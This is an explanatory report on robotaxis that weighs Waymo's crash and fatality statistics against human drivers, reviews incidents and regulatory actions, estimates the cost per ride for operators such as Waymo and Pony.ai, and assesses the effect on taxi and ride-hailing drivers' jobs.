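Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the main peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from the reports that American companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021. For human drivers, they used police crash records and estimates of the total distance driven in the same areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet offer driverless rides to the public.

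The study sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest improvement at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. The 95% confidence interval (the range that fits the data after allowing for chance) was 87% to 99%. Waymo also had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, with a wider interval of 39% to 99% because such crashes are rare.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and added Atlanta:

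| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark car itself | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The 82% reduction in injury crashes is quite certain, because it compares about 183 crashes with the 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between 79% and 85%. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. That count may also rise, because Waymo doesn't include a possible serious injury until it has the police report.

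At the human rate, Waymo would have had 93 crashes that injured pedestrians, but it had seven. Its weakest result is for rear-end crashes, where it had 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. These now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid running a red light or hitting a tree, but can do much less to avoid being hit from behind.

### Does the comparison hold up?

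The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports on 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about only 22% of them. Many of the rest were tiny bumps that companies had to report but most people would not.

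Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that seemed worth reporting in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The IIHS method relies on judgement, and the companies write the crash descriptions. Police involvement can serve as a rough check. According to the shares that Teoh and colleagues give, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, compared with the 159 that the researchers counted as worth reporting. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would lower the reduction from 68% to about 64%, so the result doesn't depend much on this judgement.

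Two IIHS researchers wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, and IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, so it is not completely independent of the company. But anyone can compare Waymo's crash list with NHTSA's records, and Waymo would find it hard to hide a large exaggeration of its mileage in California, where the state collects trip data.

#### Unreported crashes

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police. Waymo adds these to the human benchmark, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction, so any unreported human crashes make Waymo's reductions in those categories look smaller than they are.

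#### Roads and times

The choice of roads matters more. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. This gives San Francisco a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, the highest of Waymo's five areas. IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, and got 1.27, the lowest of its four areas.

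The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. The choice of area probably explains much of why IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's weighting makes sense for a service concentrated in the dense part of the city, but it means the size of the reduction depends partly on a model.

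Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is 55% lower than the IIHS's overall human rate of 1.49, even though this comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo. Waymo's rate includes every alleged injury, while the human rate includes only crashes that police recorded across whole urban regions. The exact size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but only a much larger error would eliminate it.

Neither study can compare crashes at the same time of day, because the data on human mileage are yearly averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The available data can't show whether this is because Waymo's cars drive more at night, when human crash rates are higher, or because they are worse at driving in the dark.

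Speed is a bigger concern. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that it was unfair to compare Waymo's driving, mostly on slow streets, with ordinary human driving. Leaving out freeways makes the comparison fairer, but the human benchmark still includes some fast main roads. The results also don't measure how safely Waymo drives on freeways.

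#### Fault

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The IIHS researchers thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times, and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Waymo's cars are hit more often, as they might be if they braked too abruptly.

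Insurance claims are another measure of fault, since people usually claim against Waymo only if they hold it responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Against newer human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

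#### Empty cars

About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across American robotaxi operators. Someone was injured in 14% of crashes when the robotaxi was empty and in 44% when it had passengers, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human-driven cars.

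Driving without passengers affects how many people are injured per crash, not how often cars crash. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is good evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for its lower injury rate.

#### Which human drivers?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating that average is not good enough. The average is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis would reduce injuries, but robotaxis mostly compete with taxi and Uber drivers, who may be safer than average.

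A July 2026 report by a Hunter College research programme and the advocacy group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire cars, according to Gothamist. Miller (2026) notes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one San Francisco crash made up a third of the statistical case. In that crash, a Tesla driver going 98 mph (158 km/h) hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo.

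If one crash made up a third of the evidence, there were probably three crashes in total. With so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4, even if New York's figures were comparable with those of other cities. Gothamist's story also includes a note about discrepancies in the New York data. For these reasons, this report can't answer the question.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

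American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a robotaxi fleet that was no safer could still drive a long way without a death.

Let r be the human death rate per mile and m the fleet's mileage. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would expect rm deaths. If deaths occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be 5% or less:

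e^(−rm) ≤ 0.05, so rm ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3

With r = 1.2 per 100 million miles, m must be at least 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles.

Waymo passed the threshold of 250 million miles in the spring of 2026. It has driven more than four million miles a week since June, so its total is probably about 360 million. But that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. It rises to about 395 million miles with one death and about 525 million with two.

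Zipper counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by January 2026 and noted that the company was not directly responsible for either. One was the high-speed crash at the San Francisco red light. In the other, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then hit the rider. At the national death rate, 360 million miles of driving would lead to about 4.3 deaths on average, but chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five, so two deaths are not enough evidence that Waymo is safer.

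The data on deaths are also too weak to show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles gave Waymo a higher death rate than the American average of one per 80 million miles. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Raifman's method counts a whole death against Waymo even if its car was one of several and was standing still. Doing the same for every human-driven car would raise the human rate too.

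The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in the four regions studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about eight fatal crashes in 360 million miles. If it has still had only two, the chance that a fleet with the human rate would have so few is between 1% and 2%.

That would be strong evidence, but only if there were no other fatal crashes. Waymo's data to June include three crashes that caused serious injury or death. These two are probably among them, so at most one other crash among those Waymo had classified could have been fatal. The second half of 2026 is less clear. The roads may not be comparable either, since many of human drivers' fatal crashes happen on faster roads than Waymo normally uses. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately.

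Philip Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles of driving. This is much more than 250 million because even a good fleet will eventually be involved in deaths. By a rough calculation, a fleet with half the national death rate would need to drive about 1.7 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was safer.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate plausible, but Waymo designed the test, and a simulation of past human mistakes can't reveal mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

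### Failures and what regulators did

The worst failure so far happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) as it pulled over to the kerb. Pulling over is usually the right thing for a Level 4 car to do after a crash, but the software had not detected that she was trapped underneath.

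California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and later fined the company for misleading regulators about what happened. NHTSA also penalised it for filing an incomplete crash report. The woman survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million, according to Zipper.

Waymo's best-known crash of 2026 was much less severe. In January, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may be true of a human who started at the same speed, but a careful driver might have passed the school more slowly. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

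#### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going round a stopped bus. Waymo filed a recall in December and said it had finished updating the software on 17 November.

The update left many failures in place. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents it had identified, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of them happened after the update. The fleet was also growing, so this doesn't necessarily mean the update made the cars worse.

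Waymo says it has received no citations since March for illegally passing stopped school buses, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but police issue a citation only if someone records the offence. The number of stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered and the share they passed illegally would be much better evidence.

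Waymo's December recall filing listed no collisions from the fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses, so the fault did not affect the company's crash rate. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even when no child is crossing, which is a good reason to track traffic violations as well as crashes.

#### Closed freeway lanes

The incidents behind California's freeway ban in November 2026 also do not appear in the crash figures. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that one car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock and three others drove into closed construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

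In the recalls that followed, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. It was still developing an update for the fault when it filed, so the ban gave protection that the recall could not yet provide.

#### Stopped cars

A power cut on 20 December 2025 left Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco intersections, and California's Public Utilities Commission looked into the failure. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross intersections where the traffic lights are out. Waymo's crash rate includes any collision with a stopped robotaxi, but not ambulance delays caused by robotaxis blocking the street.

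Baidu had the same kind of failure in Wuhan, but Chinese regulators reacted much more strongly, freezing new permits nationwide. Smaller incidents had already raised concerns in China. In August 2025 a Baidu robotaxi carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, and that December a robotaxi from the company Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou.

### Why one fault can affect a whole fleet

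Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, so if one misreads the cones at a construction site, the next will probably get it right. Waymo's cars run much the same software, and a layout that confuses one is likely to confuse the others, as the three incidents near Burlingame suggest. Rivers reports that the November recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's cars, though another count gave 3,871.

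Robotaxis can also fail together because they depend on the same outside service. Waymo's cars depended on remote staff during the San Francisco power cut, and Baidu's apparently depended on a cloud platform in Wuhan. More cars would have made both failures worse, because each one adds to the queue for help and blocks more lanes.

Shared software also has a large advantage, because engineers can send a working fix to every car within days, whereas teaching thousands of human drivers to stop for school buses takes much longer. Companies can reduce the risk of a bad update by trying it in a few cars first. They can also order the whole fleet to stop, but stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous too, as the stoppage in Wuhan showed.

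Past mileage is also limited as evidence of safety because a single fault can affect a whole fleet. The calculation for deaths assumes that they occur independently, but one bad update could cause several in a day. Koopman warned Zipper that new software could suddenly turn the cars into a "death machine", and suggested that companies restart their safety records after major updates.

Restarting the safety record after every software update would discard useful evidence, since most updates leave much of the driving unchanged. Publishing results for each half-year would be more practical. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and human drivers would have had nearly 380 injury crashes over that distance. That much driving is easily enough to detect a serious decline in Waymo's safety within months.

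The combined figures show no such decline. According to Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers for its mileage through December 2025. It reported 95% fewer through June. But these figures can't rule out a fault that appears only in conditions the cars have not yet met, such as an earthquake that cuts off the mobile network.

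### What other operators disclose

American companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash. For example, the institute found 10 Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024 that seemed worth reporting to the police. That would be a very good record if Zoox's cars had driven 50 million miles, but a terrible one if they had driven only 500,000.

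Tesla's record is even harder to judge because the company withheld descriptions of its early robotaxi crashes in Austin as confidential. Tesla publishes crash rates for customers who use its driver-assistance system, but those customers supervise the car and prevent some of its mistakes, so the rates don't measure how safe a Tesla is with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' robotaxis are. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, counting even minor crashes. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million driverless miles, slightly fewer than human Uber drivers, while Cruise had around 60. Cruise's crash rate was about four times Waymo's, even though both companies had Level 4 cars with lidar and permission to carry passengers in the same city.

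The types of crashes a company has don't show how often it crashes, either. Jang found that robotaxis other than Waymo's also rarely ran into the car in front. Most of the driverless crashes in that group were Cruise's, so a company's cars can rarely hit the car in front and still crash often.

The Chinese operator Baidu publishes the distance its cars drive, but China has no public crash database like NHTSA's to compare it with. Baidu said in late 2025 that its cars had one airbag deployment per 10.1 million km, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 per million miles counting only airbags in its own cars, and 0.29 counting those in any vehicle involved. It is unclear which of these Baidu counted, so its record could be better or worse than Waymo's. Even if that were clear, outsiders would need individual crash reports to check Baidu's number, and crash rates for human drivers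 in the same Chinese cities to compare it with.

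## Does a robotaxi cost less to run than a taxi with a driver?

A busy robotaxi probably costs less per ride than a taxi with a driver, if you count only the car and the people who keep it running. The companies still lose a lot of money because fares also have to cover engineers and expansion into new cities. Passengers don't necessarily save money, since a Waymo ride in San Francisco still cost more than an Uber at the start of 2026.

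### What replaces the driver's pay

According to the IEA, the driver accounts for over half the total cost of an ordinary taxi service. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a study of public transport planning, estimates that a driver costs $1.39 a mile and the vehicle $0.82, so the driver accounts for 63% of their combined cost.

A robotaxi company doesn't pay drivers, but it has to buy sensors and computers, do more maintenance and staff a control centre. It also needs depots where people park, charge and clean the cars. Uber avoids most of these costs because its drivers usually bring their own cars, look after them and bear the loss when business is slow. A robotaxi company has to pay for its cars even when few people want rides, such as at four in the morning.

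The cars have become much cheaper. According to the IEA, Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace had 40 sensors and cost more than $100,000. Waymo has since brought the cost down to about $70,000 by using fewer sensors and cheaper electric cars. Baidu said in 2025 that its RT6 cost less than $30,000 to manufacture, partly because lidar prices in China had fallen steeply. Waymo's and Baidu's figures may not be fully comparable, since a manufacturing cost can leave out things a buyer would pay for.

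Other Chinese companies report similar savings. WeRide told Wang that it had halved the cost of its self-driving kit. Pony.ai expected to cut the cost of its kit by another 20% in 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). It expected the memory chip shortage to have little effect because it had bought chips before prices rose.

### The cost of one ride

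A car that gives 20 rides a day for five years gives 36,500 rides. A $70,000 car therefore costs about $1.92 per ride and a $30,000 car about $0.82. These figures leave out interest and any resale value.

The other costs are less certain because no company publishes a full breakdown. The table gives a rough estimate for an American service whose cars cost $70,000 each.

| Cost | Basis | Per ride |
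|---|---|---|
| Car | $70,000 over five years | $1.92 |
| Cleaning and other depot work | assumed one hour of work per car per day | $1.50 |
| Remote assistance | one person for 43 cars, as at Waymo in February 2026 | $0.84 |
| Repairs and tyres | assumed 10 cents a mile | $0.80 |
| Charging | assumed 0.35 kWh a mile at 20 cents per kWh | $0.56 |
| Insurance | 40% of an assumed $10,000 a year for an ordinary taxi | $0.55 |
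| Parking and mobile data | assumed $10 a day | $0.50 |
| **Total** | | **$6.67** |

The estimate assumes that staff cost $30 an hour, including overheads. It also assumes that the car drives eight miles per ride, half of them without a passenger, which is close to what Waymo's weekly mileage and ride figures imply. The insurance figure comes from Pony.ai, which says its latest robotaxis cost about 40% as much to insure as taxis with drivers, down from about 50% in 2025. That ratio is for China, and an American insurer might charge more.

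At $2.21 a mile for driver and vehicle, a taxi with a driver would cost about $17.70 over the same eight miles, including $11.10 for the driver. Human drivers may cover fewer empty miles, and if a driver needed only six miles per ride, the cost would fall to about $13.30. The robotaxi would be cheaper even if every cost except the car were double the table's figure, which would bring its total to about $11.40.

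The cost of a ride depends heavily on how many rides the car gives. In general,

cost per ride = (C + D + 24w ÷ k) ÷ n + md

where C is the daily cost of the car, D the other daily costs, w the hourly cost of a remote assistant, k the number of cars per assistant, n the number of rides a day, m the cost per mile and d the miles driven per ride. In the example, C is $38.36, D is about $51 and md is $1.36. Changing only n and k gives these results:

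| Rides per day | 10 cars per assistant | 43 cars per assistant | 100 cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $17.50 | $12.00 | $11.00 |
| 20 | $9.40 | $6.70 | $6.20 |
| 30 | $6.70 | $4.90 | $4.60 |

Raising the number of cars per assistant saves the most at first. At 20 rides a day, going from 10 cars to 43 saves about $2.80 a ride, but going from 43 to 100 saves only about 50 cents more. A safety operator in every car around the clock would add $36 a ride, so a service is unlikely to make money until it can remove the operators.

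Once it has, extra rides lower the cost per ride more than a cheaper car does. Going from 20 to 30 rides a day saves about $1.80 per ride, while replacing the $70,000 car with a $30,000 one saves $1.10. But extra rides wear out the car sooner. Even at 20 rides a day, it would drive about 290,000 miles in five years, and it might need a new battery or sensors before then.

Empty mileage costs more than the table shows. The four empty miles per ride add only about 70 cents for electricity, repairs and tyres, but they also take time that the car could spend carrying someone. A company can reduce them by keeping cars close to where people order rides, which is easier with a large fleet in a dense area.

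### Why some estimates are much higher

BCG, however, says today's robotaxis cost more to operate than ordinary taxis, with average costs above $8 per kilometre in some markets. At $8, a four-mile (6.4 km) ride would cost about $51. In the example above, a ride costs that much only if the car gives about two rides a day. BCG's figure is therefore plausible for a small new service, or one that still has safety operators, but it is a poor guide to a busy fleet. BCG expects American costs to fall to around 80 cents per kilometre by 2035, compared with about $1.04 in the example.

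The example also leaves out the cost of opening a city, which BCG estimates at $15 million to $30 million in the United States, mostly for software, connectivity and mapping. Spread over five years at 20 rides per car per day, this would add $1.40 to $2.70 per ride for a fleet of 300 cars, but only 35 to 70 cents for a fleet of 1,200. This is another reason Waymo puts so many cars into each of its main cities.

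### Pony.ai's profit per car

Pony.ai offers the best test of these estimates because it has published both revenue and rides per car. In November 2025 it announced that its newest robotaxis had broken even in Guangzhou, with about 299 yuan of net revenue and 23 rides per car per day, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Particle.news' *Pony.ai Reports 72% Q3 Growth* reports that the ride figure covers only the first two weeks of commercial service. That is too short to show much about repairs, especially on new cars.

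Pony.ai's claim for Shenzhen covers all of February 2026, when its cars there averaged 338 yuan in revenue and 23 rides a day, according to *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*. ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Achieves Per-Robotaxi Profitability in China’s Two Cities* (2026) converts the 338 yuan to $49.30. If the cars covered their costs, the average ride cost at most about $2.14 to provide, less than a third of the American estimate. Cheaper cars and much lower wages could explain most of the difference.

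More rides per car probably made the largest difference to Pony.ai's result. Its Chinese fleet averaged only 15 rides a day per car for most of 2025. At that rate, with the same daily cost per car as in Shenzhen, each ride would have cost $3.29, about 50% more than in Shenzhen.

By November 2026 Pony.ai was still reporting a profit per car in both cities. Its chief financial officer, Leo Wang, told investors that the calculation includes depreciation, charging, staff, cleaning and repairs, insurance, parking and mobile data (National Business Daily, 2026, *Is a Robotaxi Profit Turning Point Emerging?*). Depreciation, which spreads the price of the car over its working life, is about half of the total cost, so the profit depends on how long the cars last. If Pony.ai assumed five years and they lasted only four, the annual cost per car would rise by about an eighth.

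Huxiu points out that the calculation leaves out research at head office, the cost of starting in new cities and expansion abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai made a gross profit of $7.9 million and had operating expenses of $76.6 million, according to ifeng. Those expenses come to about $300 a day for every robotaxi it had at the end of September, six times what a car in Shenzhen earned a day in February. Some of the expenses belong to its truck business, but the gap is still very large.

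Wang has said Pony.ai needs 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis before it takes in more cash than it spends. If its expenses stayed at their present level, each of those cars would have to earn $17 to $21 a day above its running costs. On its best day in March, Pony.ai's revenue in Shenzhen reached 394 yuan per car, only about $8 more than the February average. The company therefore needs lower costs, higher fares abroad or profits from its other businesses, as well as a much larger fleet.

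### WeRide and the rest of the industry

WeRide also says its Guangzhou robotaxis now cover their costs. Its cars in China averaged more than 21 rides each per day in the second quarter of 2026, 24% more than in the first, according to The Bamboo Works. If the daily cost of running a car stayed the same, the cost per ride fell by about a fifth.

WeRide's cars in Abu Dhabi received 15 to 20 ride requests a day early in 2026, and the company expected to make a profit once it had around 200 cars there. Its fleet has probably passed that number. In November its chief financial officer, Li Xuan, said the robotaxi business abroad was profitable for both WeRide and its local partners.

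WeRide's own profit abroad is plausible, because it sells the cars to its partners and then takes a share of the revenue for about six years. But WeRide can profit from a sale even if the car never earns back its price. The partners' accounts would be better evidence of whether the cars make money. Most of the cars are too new to have paid for themselves, so the partners' profit presumably means that fares have exceeded running costs and depreciation so far.

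WeRide as a whole lost 310 million yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 321.5 million. Like Pony.ai, it spent more on research than it took in. Li expects positive cash flow in at least one quarter by 2028, and the company aims to break even for a full year in 2029.

Waymo's profitability is harder to judge because Alphabet does not report Waymo's profit or loss separately. If each car gave 20 rides a day at $17.25, the price of a typical San Francisco ride at the turn of the year, it would bring in $345 a day. After the running costs in the example, about $210 would remain, or some $300 million a year for 4,000 cars. General Motors spent over 30 times that annual amount on Cruise before giving up, so Waymo could easily be making money on each ride and still be losing a great deal overall.

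Fares also bring in far less than investors have put in. Berg Insight estimates that passengers paid $260 million for robotaxi rides worldwide in 2025, according to Malinga. Waymo alone raised about 60 times as much in February 2026. Berg Insight counted 6,500 cars at the end of 2025, but the average during the year was probably closer to 4,700, which works out to about $150 in fares per car per day. A Pony.ai car in Shenzhen earns less from 23 rides than a Waymo car in San Francisco earns from three, so $150 is a plausible average for the industry.

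Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue was $17.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $70 a day for each car it had at the end of September. That is well above the $49 a day its cars each earned in Shenzhen, because the total includes car sales to partners as well as fares.

### Waymo, Uber and Lyft in San Francisco

The best price comparisons come from Obi, an app that shows fares from several ride-hailing companies. In spring 2025 it collected nearly 90,000 price offers in San Francisco and compared those for the same routes at the same times. TechCrunch's *Waymo rides cost more than Uber or Lyft* reported average prices of $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Waymo was 31% more expensive than Uber and 41% more than Lyft.

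Obi (2026) repeated the study between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, this time including Tesla:

| Service | Median fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $7.39 | 15.3 minutes |
| Lyft | $12.99 | 5.1 minutes |
| Uber | $14.94 | 3.2 minutes |
| Waymo | $17.25 | 5.7 minutes |

The waiting times come from TechCrunch. Obi reports that Waymo rides still cost 12% to 27% more than Uber and Lyft rides. The gap has narrowed partly because Waymo became cheaper and partly because Uber and Lyft raised their prices. Based on median prices, the gap is 15% with Uber and 33% with Lyft, so Obi probably calculated its range from averages.

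Tesla's low fares are weak evidence of what a robotaxi costs to run, because its Bay Area cars had an employee in the driver's seat. Tesla was paying for both a driver and the technology while charging half as much as Uber, so it was almost certainly losing money on each ride. The wait was long because Tesla had so few cars there, about 156 compared with roughly 1,000 Waymos, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

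### Why people pay more

Tips account for much, but not all, of the fare difference between Waymo and Uber. Waymo's passengers have nobody to tip, while a 15% tip would raise Uber's median fare to $17.18, seven cents below Waymo's. Someone who never tips still pays more for a Waymo.

Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* attributes Waymo's appeal to privacy and predictability, since there is no driver to cancel, make small talk or take a wrong turn. Waymo had few enough cars in 2025 that it could fill them with the customers who cared most about these advantages. Its average wait rose from 4.3 minutes in spring to 5.7 in winter, which suggests it had little reason to cut prices further.

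Waymo also sells shorter waits directly. In June 2026 it introduced a $29.99 monthly subscription that gives frequent riders priority for the next available car, free cancellations and 10% back in credits, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*. The credits cover the fee only after about $300 of rides a month, or 17 rides at the median San Francisco fare, so subscribers who spend less are paying for convenience.

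High prices may not last. Waymo gave fewer rides in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, although its cars drove more miles. If it keeps adding cars faster than customers, it will probably have to compete more on price. Other companies' robotaxis aren't cheap either. In August, Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported that a Zoox ride could cost more than an Uber.

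The IEA says that robotaxis cost passengers more than other ride-hailing services in China too, though the gap has narrowed. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with Didi as detailed as Obi's. Pony.ai's revenue was about 15 yuan per ride, but it is unclear how long those rides were or what Didi would have charged for them.

Pony.ai says it broke even without relying on discounts, because people will pay extra at busy times and in places where cars are hard to get. It gives the example of a snowstorm in Beijing in March 2026, when its robotaxis kept running and orders rose sharply. But BCG says most robotaxi companies still keep fares below their operating costs to attract customers. Both could be true, because a company can charge full price in central Shenzhen while discounting rides in a city where few people have tried a robotaxi.

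## What happens to drivers' jobs?

The 8,000 robotaxis counted by the IEA could do the work of roughly 16,000 to 31,000 full-time drivers, while millions of people drive taxis and ride-hailing cars in the United States and China. In the American cities with robotaxis, drivers now complete fewer trips an hour. It is less clear whether their earnings have fallen, and some of the pressure on them comes from the growing number of human drivers.

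### How many drivers could 8,000 cars replace?

Official counts of American taxi and ride-hailing drivers differ widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* gives 204,000 in 2024, 92% of them self-employed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Businesses are Key Contributors to Gig Activities and Economic Growth Nationally* (2025) counts 1,355,360 people who worked for themselves in taxi and limousine services in 2023. They took in an average of about $29,400 before paying for fuel and repairs, so many must drive part-time. The lower count is probably closer to the number of people who make their living mainly from driving.

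China has about 2 million taxis and more than 5 million ride-hailing cars, according to Caixin Global (2025). It has more licensed drivers than cars. The Guangdong Department of Transport's *Taxi Market Monitoring Report for the First Half of 2025* lists 1.38 million ride-hailing licences for 592,000 cars in that province. In January 2026, officials in Nanjing counted about 150,000 licensed drivers for 57,000 cars. Many people evidently hold a licence without driving every day.

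If each robotaxi gives 20 rides a day and a human driver gives 14 per shift, 8,000 robotaxis cover about 11,400 shifts a day. This is a low estimate of the work robotaxis could replace. Fourteen rides is about the daily average for a ride-hailing car in the southern Chinese city of Shantou, according to the Shantou government's *Taxi Market Monitoring Report* (2025).

The high estimate comes from Sergio Avedian, a ride-hailing driver and commentator, who told The Urban Legend (2026), a school newspaper, that a Waymo can drive 22 hours a day and replaces three to four people. Twenty-two hours is 2.75 eight-hour shifts, or 22,000 shifts a day for 8,000 cars. A full-time driver works five days out of seven, so the low and high estimates come to about 16,000 and 31,000 drivers.

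The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, because the higher one is right only if the cars are as busy at four in the morning as a driver is during a normal shift. Both figures are also based on the assumption that every passenger would otherwise have paid a human driver, though some would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

With about 13,000 robotaxis in autumn 2026, the range rises to 26,000–50,000 drivers. Waymo's 4,000 cars account for 8,000 to 15,000 of these, which is 4% to 8% of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count but only about 1% of the Census Bureau's. That is enough to matter because most of the cars are in a handful of cities.

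In China, robotaxis' share of rides is much smaller. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Transportation*, which relays official data, gives 977 million ride-hailing orders for May 2026, or 31.5 million a day. Even if China had 7,500 robotaxis and each gave 20 rides a day, their rides would equal less than 0.5% of that daily figure.

### Trips and pay in San Francisco and other American cities

The IEA dates Waymo's lead over Lyft in San Francisco to 2025, and Underscore SF reports that figures published that June by the data firm YipitData showed Waymo ahead. But YipitData measured gross bookings, the money customers pay, and Waymo's average fare that spring was 41% higher than Lyft's. At equal gross bookings, Waymo would have given about 30% fewer rides, so it probably passed Lyft in rides somewhat later than in gross bookings.

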